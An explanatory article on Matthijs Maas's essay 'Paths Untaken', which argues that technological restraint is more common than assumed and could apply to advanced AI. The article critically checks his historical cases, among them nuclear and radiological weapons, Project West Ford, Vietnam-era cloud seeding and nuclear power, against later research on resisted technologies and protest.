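# "Paths Untaken": Matthijs Maas on technological restraint and its lessons for AI

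## What is "Paths Untaken", and what does it argue?

*Paths Untaken* (2022) is a short essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas about technologies that people could have built, or could have built much sooner, but did not. Maas argues that such cases are more common than most people assume. If he is right, anyone who thinks the world could never slow down or give up advanced AI (AI able to match or exceed people across most intellectual work) should be somewhat less sure. Maas claims that slowing down might be more feasible than it looks if it ever became necessary, but he does not recommend doing so.

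The essay began as a talk of the same title, which Maas gave on 10 June 2022 at the *2022 Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law*. According to The Faculty Lounge's *Call for Proposals* (2021), the organisers were the University of Hamburg and the Legal Priorities Project, a research group concerned with law and the long-term future. Verfassungsblog, an academic blog on constitutional law, published the written version on 9 August 2022 in an online debate called "Longtermism and the Law". The next day Maas posted a lightly edited copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who worry about risks from AI.

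Maas is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and holds a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen. He worked in diplomacy and in security think tanks before turning to AI, according to LawAI's page *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*. He did much of the research on restraint at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Longtermism, the theme of the debate, is the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, who describe it this way in Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), use "legal longtermism" for the related claim that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. Whether law can do so is a separate matter, and one that bears on Maas's topic, because giving up a technology for good means keeping a decision in force for a very long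 time. In a survey of over 500 legal academics, Martínez and Winter found that 74.5% thought law could feasibly and predictably influence the world a century or more from now. For a thousand years or more, the figure was 40.9%. (These numbers measure how confident lawyers are, of course, which may have little to do with how long laws last.)

### Bill Joy's question

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and a large government's budget, and he did not expect the new technologies to require either. He also saw no workable way to shield people from them. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", which meant "to limit development of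 the technologies that are too dangerous".

Maas considers Joy's understanding of the particular dangers outdated in some ways, but he takes up Joy's underlying question of whether people could delay or give up a powerful technology if protecting the long-term future required it.

Maas's own term is technological restraint, by which he means a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. This excludes a pause with an end date, but a state that designs and tests a weapon and never fields it would still qualify. He does not always keep to this definition. He also asks whether AI progress should slow or halt until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can align the technology (make it act in accordance with human values) and keep it under control, which is a conditional pause. Some of his historical examples are only delays, in which a technology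 came later than it could have but nobody had decided to hold it back.

Many people who have considered Joy's question for AI think the answer is no. One reason is competition. A company or state that gives up AI unilaterally loses large economic and military advantages, and it may achieve nothing, because less scrupulous developers can take its place.

Coordinated restraint would solve that problem in principle, but the skeptics doubt that anyone could make it work. They argue that states would struggle to negotiate, monitor and enforce a global ban because AI changes quickly, the stakes are high for every party, and the technology is dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. In 2010, the law professor John McGinnis raised much the same objection to Joy's proposal, adding that AI research is easy to hide.

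### The argument, step by step

Maas's answer to the skeptics runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventors, companies and governments have delayed or dropped many promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought inevitable.
2. People easily miss these cases or misread them. New weapons and failed treaties stay in memory, while a cancelled project becomes a footnote, and those who do come across it tend to assume that it could never have worked.
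3. Restraint is therefore likelier than it looks, and the prospects for restraining a future technology are somewhat better than the skeptics believe.
4. AI lacks several of the features that helped in the past, such as a long development path with nothing useful to sell along the way. Restraint would still be difficult.
5. Restraint nonetheless deserves study as a backup strategy, in case slowing or stopping AI ever becomes necessary.

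Maas reasons from history to the future using what forecasters call the outside view, which means judging a case by how often similar cases turned out a certain way. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case. Maas largely grants the skeptics' inside-view points that rivalry over AI is strong and that a ban would be hard to verify and enforce. But he replies that this kind of reasoning would have given the wrong answer for a fair number of earlier technologies. He judges the record of restraint to be imperfect, but better than one would predict from the actors' rational interests and better than people at the time often expected.

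The argument depends heavily on those two comparisons, which Maas asserts more than he demonstrates. He does not count how often governments or companies built a dangerous technology and how often they held back, and he gives no probability of restraint for AI. In the forum copy he writes that the history should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraining future technologies, but the fourth step is a reason to be less optimistic about AI in particular.

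Maas considers why the cases happened as well as how many there are. Some programmes ended because decision-makers thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others seem to have ended because of political instability, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling. In a few cases, he thinks, people held back out of genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Maas sees several places where legal scholars might intervene, because this range of causes gives law more to do than if technologies failed only because they did not work.

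Treaties are the obvious one, but his suggestions go beyond them. Lawyers could influence how policymakers perceive AI, or change the interests of the institutions that compete over it. They could also help redirect investment in the hardware that AI depends on. This last idea borrows from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who uses the term "hardware lottery" for a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and not because it is the best idea. If existing chips can favour one line of research by accident, a government might be able to disfavour one on purpose. Maas offers this as something to explore, and does not work out how a government would do it. (He also notes that changes of regime have brought about restraint, and sensibly leaves those outside the scope of legal work.)

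### When would a longtermist want restraint?

Maas explains why longtermists have generally held that people should eventually build advanced AI, even though they were among the first to warn that it could threaten humanity's survival. Safely aligned AI could bring enormous scientific progress and wealth. It could also help humanity survive other global catastrophic risks, which may require solutions that people cannot find unaided. Under some moral frameworks, AI systems could themselves have moral standing or value.

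The exception arises because the case for building it depends heavily on alignment succeeding. Maas says a longtermist might favour permanently relinquishing at least certain forms of AI if safe alignment looked astronomically unlikely. The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the more they should prefer what he calls containment.

That demanding condition makes sense for permanent relinquishment in particular. If humanity will last for millions of years, as a longtermist may expect, getting aligned AI some decades late loses relatively little, while never getting it loses all of its benefits. A longtermist could therefore support a long delay on much weaker grounds than a permanent ban, provided that the other catastrophic risks do not strike in the meantime. Maas's ethical discussion is mainly about permanent relinquishment, but much of the practical interest in his argument concerns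 slowing down.

In 2022, Maas wrote in the forum copy that he did not yet think restraint was warranted, or that it compared well with other work on AI governance. Elsewhere on the forum, he described a weakly held preference for spreading effort across many strategies and switching to containment only if the chance of solving alignment was extremely low.

He has repeated the caveats since. In Chalmers' *Pausing AI?* (2023), the announcement of a seminar he gave for the Swedish university, the abstract lists what the history does not establish:

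- that restraint for AI is currently desirable;
- that it would be easy;
- that it would be wise;
- that it would be competitive with other strategies.

A reader can accept everything Maas says about feasibility and still oppose restraint, for instance because they think the benefits of AI are too large to postpone or the powers needed to enforce restraint would themselves be dangerous. The forum copy adds the caveat that the essay is an initial primer on research in progress and that many of the case studies need further analysis.

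### The longlist and the missing report

The essay names roughly twenty cases, most of them in a few words. It draws on a much longer online table, which Maas described in forum comments as a preliminary longlist of about 160 candidate cases. The table covers restraint that one actor chose alone, that several actors coordinated, or that outsiders imposed. For each case, Maas rated how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons transfer to artificial general intelligence, and he labelled these ratings subjective. The 160 cases are leads for further research, and an unknown share of them may turn out to be ordinary failures or technologies that were merely slow to arrive.

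Maas presented the work at least twice more in 2023. He gave the online seminar at Chalmers on 25 April, and its abstract has the same structure as the essay. But it describes the study of restraint as an "interesting, legitimate and useful part" of a toolset for steering technology, whereas in 2022 Maas had called it a "key pillar" of a longtermist legal research portfolio. On 6 June the philosopher John Danaher released *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023), a podcast episode in which he and Maas discuss the case studies in some detail. Danaher's description refers to "apparently successful" slowdowns, which seems the right wording because the cases still needed checking.

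Maas had also promised fuller written versions. In one undated comment, he said the longlist would become a paper or post "within the next month or so". His other comments about the project link to the essay, but this one doesn't, so it may well predate the essay, which could then be the post he meant.

The forum copy also announces a profile of the "Containing" approach, which would discuss the advantages and risks of pursuing restraint in more detail. The profile was to be part of a series on fifteen strategic perspectives on AI governance, in which "Containing" means coordinating to ensure that transformative AI arrives late or never.

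The rest of the series does not seem to have appeared. Maas's forum profile shows only two entries, both introductory and both from 2 July 2022. The latest post listed there is from November 2023. At some point Maas told another forum user "I will!", probably in answer to a question about whether he would continue the series. He added that the result would probably be a long report, which was then still in draft. LawAI's list of his recent publications includes no such report on restraint, but the list is a selection, and a draft may have circulated privately.

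Maas covers the subject only briefly in his published work. His long literature review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), has a single entry on technological delay and restraint among dozens of lessons from history. The entry attributes past cases to regulation, public opposition and historical contingency, and mentions nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified crops alongside weapons. The review also lists pauses and permanent moratoria among other people's policy proposals, without ranking them.

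Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) shares the essay's premise that the path of AI is "not preordained", but it is about designing international institutions. In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) praises its framework but writes that Maas says less about why actors who profit from the speed of technological change would voluntarily accept mechanisms of self-restraint. Her criticism is close to the skeptics' first objection from 2022. The report that might have answered that objection at length is still missing.

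## Do its historical cases show restraint?

Without the longer report, Maas's history rests on the cases he names in the essay, which he sorts into two lists. The first contains delays, some of them centuries long, which he puts down to six kinds of cause:

- Nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Investors were unsure about the law. In England they left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because many people believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them.
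- Local tastes favoured something else, which is how Maas explains the decline of early electric cars.
- A government stood in the way. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of early modern Japan, banned firearms for 250 years.
- Officials fought among themselves. Infighting held up India's nuclear weapon and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier technical choices drew money and attention elsewhere, as may have happened to neural networks.

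The second list contains technologies that someone considered but did not pursue, or began and then dropped. Most are military, including radiological weapons, weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft, exotic ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The civilian cases include OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet, and the French hovertrain.

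Most of the delays don't fit Maas's own definition of restraint, which requires a decision. No one decided against the flying shuttle. The sawmill investors did make decisions, but they were avoiding a legal risk that did not exist. India and the Soviet Union wanted their weapons and eventually got them. If Maas describes the Tokugawa case correctly, it is the only one in which an authority kept a working technology out of use. The other delays support the weaker claim that a useful technology can arrive much later than it could have.

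The second list looks more promising because it contains actual decisions, but people stop work on a technology for different reasons. The technology may not work well enough (failure), or something else may do the same job better (redundancy). Sometimes people give up a technology they still expect to be useful (choice). In other cases, nobody stops work and the technology just comes later (postponement).

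Maas's definition of restraint leaves out motive, so it includes a government that permanently abandons a useless weapon. But his argument against the skeptics needs cases where states chose to give up weapons they had a use for, because the skeptics never doubted that states abandon useless ones.

### Electric cars and Tokugawa firearms

Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. He thinks they declined because buyers came to see combustion engines as more masculine and liked the idea of touring.

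A commenter on the forum copy found this deeply implausible, though they admitted they had not looked into it closely. They thought it far more likely that batteries could not match the combustion engine until lithium-ion cells arrived. Another reader replied that technical and cultural causes cannot be separated, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand-cranking. This reader added that electric cars also polluted much less, and that investors might have put more money into improving them if buyers had cared more about pollution. A commenter also noted that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and asked for a cultural effect of comparable size.

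The battery figure is less decisive than it looks, because progress after 1990 is little evidence of how good a battery could have been in 1910 with more investment. Still, touring requires range, so the taste for touring, one of the two Maas mentions, was partly a preference for the car that could go further.

The dispute hardly matters to the question of restraint. On either account, buyers picked the car they preferred and nobody decided to withhold the other one, so this is a case of postponement rather than restraint.

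The Tokugawa case would be much better evidence, since guns certainly worked and a government supposedly kept them out of use for two and a half centuries. But Maas gives it a single phrase, and much of its value as evidence depends on what "ban" means. If the shogunate licensed gun owners or confined guns to its own armouries, it was controlling who could have the technology, as rulers often do, rather than giving it up. The essay does not establish whether the shogunate gave up guns or only restricted access to them, so the case should not count for much until someone checks it against the work of historians of Japan.

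### Project West Ford

In the 1950s, long-distance military radio depended on the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio signals. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could disrupt this layer. An American test in August 1958 blacked out radio over the Pacific for several hours, as Barentine (2025) recounts in *‘Setting Fire to the Last Forest’*. That summer, engineers proposed putting a belt of tiny copper wires in orbit to reflect microwaves, as a substitute that no enemy could easily destroy.

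The first launch, in October 1961, failed because the dispenser released no needles. The second, in May 1963, created a belt of 480 million needles, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Looking Back*, written by a former assistant director of the laboratory, which ran the project. Engineers used the belt to send voice, data and teletype between Massachusetts and California. They had designed the needles to fall out of orbit after a few years, and by late 1965 the belt was gone.

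Astronomers had protested fiercely, fearing that the needles would scatter light and interfere with radio telescopes. In response, President Kennedy approved a policy in August 1961 that the government would launch no more belts until scientists had evaluated the experiment and it had developed safeguards against harm to science. The Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences later concluded that the belt had not interfered with optical or radio astronomy, according to Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964).

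It would be natural to assume that the protests killed the project. The Pentagon's own advisers gave a different reason in the Defense Science Board's *West Ford Communication Techniques* (1965), in which a subcommittee compared a new belt with active satellites, which amplify a signal and send it on. When engineers first proposed the needles, rockets were unreliable and active satellites did not last long. By 1965 both had improved. A satellite could carry about 80,000 bits per second, while West Ford typically managed tens or hundreds per channel. For the price of a belt, the Pentagon could double the number of satellites it planned to launch. The belt was clearly better only under very heavy jamming, and the subcommittee advised giving it no further consideration unless the military could show a pressing need for that. (Paul Rosen, an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory, later recalled that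 the belt would have suited a message like "Go" and not much else, as Barentine reports.)

The subcommittee had been asked to weigh possible harm from the needles, but its members decided they didn't need to because the military case had already failed. They did say that the most economical belt then under study would very likely endanger more than one branch of science. It would contain 800 kilograms of wire, compared with about 34 kilograms in the experiment, and would stay in orbit indefinitely.

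So Kennedy's policy might well have blocked a permanent belt, and it is better evidence of restraint than the cancellation Maas cites. But nobody tested the policy, because active satellites had made the needles redundant.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed and tested such weapons after the Second World War, and both stopped by the late 1950s. Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, who wrote a comparative history of the two programmes, gave three reasons in an interview with Kaplan in *Death Dust*. The weapons were difficult to produce and maintain, they came to look less useful than chemical and nuclear weapons, and neither government felt very threatened by the other's programme.

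The details mostly suggest that the programmes failed or became redundant. The Americans had settled on the isotope tantalum-182 but had no dedicated facilities for producing it, because plutonium for nuclear bombs took priority. Unlike the American programme, the Soviet one had senior advocates, and it faded once they were gone.

However, Bidgood, Meyer and Potter, in *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, call the outcome "by no means preordained" and mention faulty intelligence among its causes. American officials had a poor idea of how large the Soviet programme was, so they saw less need to invest in their own. Better information might have produced a race, which is an uncomfortable lesson for anyone who wants to repeat the result.

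Maas adds in the forum copy that the weapons were abandoned "even after an attempted treaty ban had failed". If he means the joint American and Soviet draft treaty, he has the order backwards. The two governments submitted it in Geneva in July 1979, about twenty years after they had stopped working on the weapons.

The stop has held up well so far. In their book *Death Dust*, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues found no evidence that any country has ever deployed a radiological weapon. But other countries were still free to pursue such weapons after the superpowers lost interest, and Iraq tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s. Russia has also shown interest in weapons that maximise contamination. Its Poseidon underwater drone reportedly carries a nuclear warhead in a cobalt shell, which would increase contamination, although weapons that rely on a nuclear explosion fall outside the usual definition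 of a radiological weapon.

### Rainmaking over Vietnam

The dates rule out Maas's claim that treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather control programmes. The main programme was Operation Popeye, in which American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh trail to turn enemy supply routes to mud. Reade (2024), in *Perception-vs-Reality*, dates it to 1966–72. The *New York Times* revealed the operation on 3 July 1972 and the Air Force shut it down two days later, according to the aviation history site Historic Wings (2013).

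The Environmental Modification Convention, which prohibits hostile use of such techniques, opened for signature only on 18 May 1977, according to a later editor's note to Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975). The exposure of Operation Popeye helped bring about the treaty. Once the details were public, American legislators began pushing for an international ban, according to Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war*.

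Publicity is the obvious explanation for a shutdown within two days, although the United States was already winding down its part in the war. The shutdown looks like a choice that public pressure forced on the government. It's less clear that the government gave up anything valuable. Crews flew 2,602 missions between 1967 and 1972, and some historians credit them with an extra 35 inches of rain during the war. But according to Lethbridge News Now, an official report cast doubt on whether the seeding had worked and stated that nobody would ever be able to verify it. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that seeding increased rainfall by up to 30 percent. Scientists dismissed this as a guess, according to Medic in the Green Time's *Operation Popeye* (2015).

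Even if the convention did not end the programme, it may have helped prevent its return. It covers only hostile uses. Peacetime cloud seeding remains legal and common, and China runs the world's largest operation.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for skeptics to dismiss, because the technology works and states want it. Maas says that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered.

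That claim depends on the words "or considered". Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. By this count 21 of the 31, or about two thirds, never got the bomb, which supports Maas. But 14 of those 21 never started a programme. Of the 17 countries that did, seven never got the bomb and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. A state that seriously tried to build the bomb was therefore slightly more likely than not (nine of 17) to get it and keep it.

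Not all the rest chose to stop, either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, and some countries may have lacked the means. Mattiacci and Jones fitted a statistical model that treats proliferation as a process with several stages and possible reversals. They found that nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a weapon, makes a state more likely both to pursue and to acquire one.

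Maas has stronger support for his claim that the record is better than people expected. After India's test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten other countries had the potential and the incentives to acquire nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them since, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. South Africa dismantled six finished warheads, which is a very clear case of a country giving up a working technology.

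The reasons were largely transactional. The United States reiterated security guarantees to allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Exporters agreed on controls over sensitive equipment. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) finds that lasting commitments to cooperate are the most effective way to persuade a state to roll back its programme, and that coercion is the most likely to backfire.

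These are real choices, and many have lasted for decades. But an ally that gave up its own bomb could still rely on America's, which is much easier than having no nuclear protection. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons. The history is good evidence that governments can limit how many states hold a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence that the leading powers would give one up.

### Nuclear-powered missiles and missile defence

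Maas writes that concerns over risks and treaty commitments led the United States to refrain from building nuclear-ramjet cruise missiles and space-based missile defences such as Project Excalibur, Zenith Star and Brilliant Pebbles. (A nuclear ramjet uses a reactor to heat incoming air, which could give a missile an enormous range.) He applies this one explanation to a wide range of projects. To show that the United States chose restraint, the essay would need evidence that officials thought each project would work and turned it down anyway, but it does not discuss this. Cost or technical doubts could explain some of the cases equally well.

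Russia has since taken up the nuclear-powered cruise missile. In October 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had tested one with global range, the Burevestnik, although many Western experts had been skeptical of it, according to Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). Work on it continues. In August 2026 both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile flights were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, and a Norwegian analyst thought Russia might be preparing a new test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

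This illustrates the skeptics' point that a rival can take up a technology another state has abandoned, although it does not mean that the United States broke its own restraint. The long gap also suggests that the idea was never so hopeless that no government would want it. It is unclear whether Russia has a usable weapon. Technical problems and delays have reportedly affected some of the six "super weapons" that Putin announced in 2018 (Cole, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, 2026).

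### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Did it work? | Did someone choose to stop? | Why? | Did the stop last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons programmes | Yes, for states with the means | Often, but many never started and some met outside force | Security guarantees, export controls, pressure from allies | Mostly |
| Radiological weapons | Poorly | Yes | Technical trouble, better alternatives, little fear of rivals | Yes for deployment, though Iraq later ran tests |
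| Weather modification in Vietnam | Unproven | Yes | Probably public exposure; the treaty came later | For hostile use, apparently; peaceful seeding continues |
| Project West Ford | Yes, at very low data rates | Yes | Active satellites did the job better | Yes |
| Tokugawa firearms | Yes | Yes, according to Maas | Government policy | About 250 years, according to Maas |
| Early electric cars | Yes, with limited range | No | Buyers preferred petrol cars; the causes are in dispute | No, they came back |
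| Nuclear-powered missiles and space-based missile defence | Uncertain | Yes, according to Maas | Risk and treaty commitments, according to Maas | Russia is now testing a nuclear-powered missile; unclear for missile defence |

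## Is restraint more common than it looks?

Even if every case in the essay were sound, twenty examples would not show that restraint is common. Maas thinks it is more common than such a list suggests, partly because he could list only publicly documented cases. Others may have left no clear records, or may involve technologies so absent today that nobody thinks to ask whether they were ever an option.

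Maas also thinks people misread the cases of restraint they do find. If a state turned down a weapon because it seemed too dangerous, a historian may later assume that the weapon could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

Maas compares these problems to the "anthropic shadow", an idea from the study of extinction risks. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that leaves no observers, so people who look back at history will always find that humanity survived, however poor the odds were. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The problems Maas describes are also selection effects, meaning distortions that arise because people are more likely to see or record some cases than others. But the comparison is loose, because nobody can recover the evidence missing from an anthropic shadow, while historians can still find records of cancelled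 weapons in archives. The bias Maas describes should therefore shrink as people look harder.

People can also overestimate how common restraint is. The Pentagon's advisers lost interest in Project West Ford for reasons other than astronomers' protests, although the outcome looks like a victory for the protesters.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much these errors could matter. Suppose engineers seriously consider 100 technologies. They build 50, drop 30 that would never have worked, and drop 20 that would have. People can only hold back from technologies they could have built, so the rate of restraint is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

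| Who is counting | Counted as restraint | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows everything | 20 | 70 | 29% |
| Someone who remembers all 50 built technologies but only 4 of the 20 workable ones that engineers dropped | 4 | 54 | 7% |
| A collector who treats every dropped technology as restraint | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Forgetting 16 cases cuts the apparent rate to about a quarter of the true one. Someone who knows about every dropped technology but mistakes 16 of the workable ones for unworkable ones gets the same result, 4 out of 54. So the bias Maas describes is possible and could be large.

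The candidates on Maas's longlist are unchecked, so some may not be real cases of restraint. The list also doesn't give the total number of comparable technologies that people could have built, including those they did build. Without that total, adding more cases doesn't show how often restraint happens.

The errors can cancel out. Someone who remembers only 4 of the 20 real cases, but mistakes 16 failures for restraint, counts 20 out of 70, a total that is correct only by luck. Maas gives good reasons to suspect an undercount, but it's hard to say whether the usual impression of restraint is too low without knowing the size of each error. Nuclear weapons are a rare case where someone has counted the attempts, and even there the result depends on what counts as an attempt.

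### Restraint when a lot is at stake

One way to improve on the longlist is to use stricter criteria. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, drew partly on Maas's spreadsheet and essay, and partly on the language model GPT-3. But she listed only technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value, and whose progress or uptake seemed drastically slower than it could be because of safety or ethical concerns.

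Her examples include fracking, human cloning and strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She finds it particularly notable that countries barely pursue genetic modification of humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to hold back.

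Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody is trying to slow a technology down. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. This was a delay and not restraint, but it is fair evidence that a strong incentive doesn't always get a technology developed quickly.

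AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, then set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This excludes weapons that states dropped because they worked badly. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied three candidates.

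Geoengineers could stop or reverse global warming by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, a taboo among scientists limited publications to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

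Outdoor geoengineering experiments have fared worse. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Large countries seem unwilling to deploy the technology without experiments that measure its risks, so blocking the experiments has also prevented deployment. This restraint may not last, because interest in geoengineering is "ramping up" as the effects of climate change intensify, according to Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025).

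**Nuclear power.** Restraint has varied widely between neighbouring countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all its plants by 1990. Heninger's companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that closing half of Germany's plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and led to 1,100 additional early deaths a year from air pollution. It puts the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accidents at about $0.2 billion a year.

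In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, as safety rules became stricter and kept changing during construction. Heninger estimates that using cheaper nuclear power instead of coal for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and little money directly.

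German and Italian voters and politicians clearly chose to restrain nuclear power. The American case is less clear, because Heninger can't tell whether activists deliberately used regulation to slow nuclear power or the regulator had no incentive to get plants built. American policy has since shifted. The White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025, and the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises the loosening of nuclear rules to power AI.

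In vaccine challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. It attributes the restraint to the incentives of medical ethics boards, which get the blame if they approve a trial that goes badly but little credit for one that goes well. Challenge trials are still uncommon, with about 30 beginning each year, or 2% of infectious-disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.

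### Who would have gained?

The sums are huge, but mostly benefits to the world. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it's unclear who could have captured the value.

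Heninger estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year from geoengineering, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would be better public health, which power companies can't charge for. It is not obvious that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier.

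Korzekwa doesn't think this settles the matter, because switching from coal to nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars in direct costs, and governments do spend money to improve public health. Still, the doubt is serious for Maas, because the skeptics argue that companies and states will not give up large advantages. The three cases show that social norms and regulators can block technologies worth a great deal to humanity, which is much weaker evidence that they can block something worth a great deal to whoever is deciding.

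Norms also work less well against secret programs. In the retitled version of his post, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa gives Soviet research on biological weapons as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. Until such a program is exposed, anyone counting cases of restraint will mistakenly include it.

The project also shares a problem with Maas's list, because it collects only cases where someone held back. Many of its other candidates have not yet been investigated, including the missile defence project Excalibur, which Maas counts as a case of restraint.

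### Can protest stop a technology?

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, chose his cases by looking at what drove each technology's development and why people wanted to stop it. The drivers he considered were who was developing the technology and how much commercial, strategic, academic and public value it had. For the opposition, he considered whether people saw the risks as catastrophic and whether there had been a "warning shot", an event that made the danger obvious.

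He then studied six cases in which protest might have mattered, and estimated how far it raised the probability of each outcome:

| Technology | Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Cancellation of a Harvard-led experiment, SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Geoengineering | Cancellation of another experiment, SPICE | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandons its programme | 1–15 |
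| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up the weapons it inherited | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Fossil fuels | Britain adopts stronger climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | Germany closes its plants | 10–30 |
| CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | National bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Genetically modified crops | Europe stops approving new ones in the late 1990s | 30–50 |

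These are rough guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He concludes that geopolitical and corporate interests can lose, and that warning shots help protesters, as the Fukushima accident did in Germany.

Genetically modified crops are probably Maas's best case, because Europe limited them even though companies expected large profits and there had been no disaster. Harrison also studied the campaign against them at greater length in *Go Mobilize*. The effect was regional, though. Europe now grows about 0.05% of the world's genetically modified crops, while farmers elsewhere kept planting them.

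CFCs are weaker evidence of restraint against self-interest. Harrison gives an estimate that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, would have brought the United States $3.5 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had taken part. DuPont, a major producer, also stood to profit from selling substitutes.

The campaigns against geoengineering stopped two university-run experiments, but a start-up released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022 and an independent researcher ran secret experiments in Britain. Universities care more about their reputations than most developers do.

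### England's machines

The evidence so far comes from technologies that would have changed one industry or one weapon. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider a much larger change, in which AI could replace human labour across most of the economy and push world economic growth above 30% a year. They ask whether regulation could prevent this, and look for earlier technologies that could raise output tenfold. They find hardly any, the closest being Neolithic farming methods and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

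England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep other countries from getting its technology. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers frequently took machines and blueprints out of the country, and skilled workers left as well. By the 1840s the bans seemed futile, and England repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology.

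But England was using the machines itself and only wanted to stop others from having them, so the failure of its bans was not a failure of restraint. The bans resembled controls on nuclear exports but were less effective. They are good evidence that a very profitable technology is hard to contain once it exists, but much weaker evidence about whether countries could agree not to develop one, since nobody tried that with the steam engine.

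Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is also compatible with much of what Maas says. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but they consider it unlikely that regulation would hold growth to historical rates for several decades.

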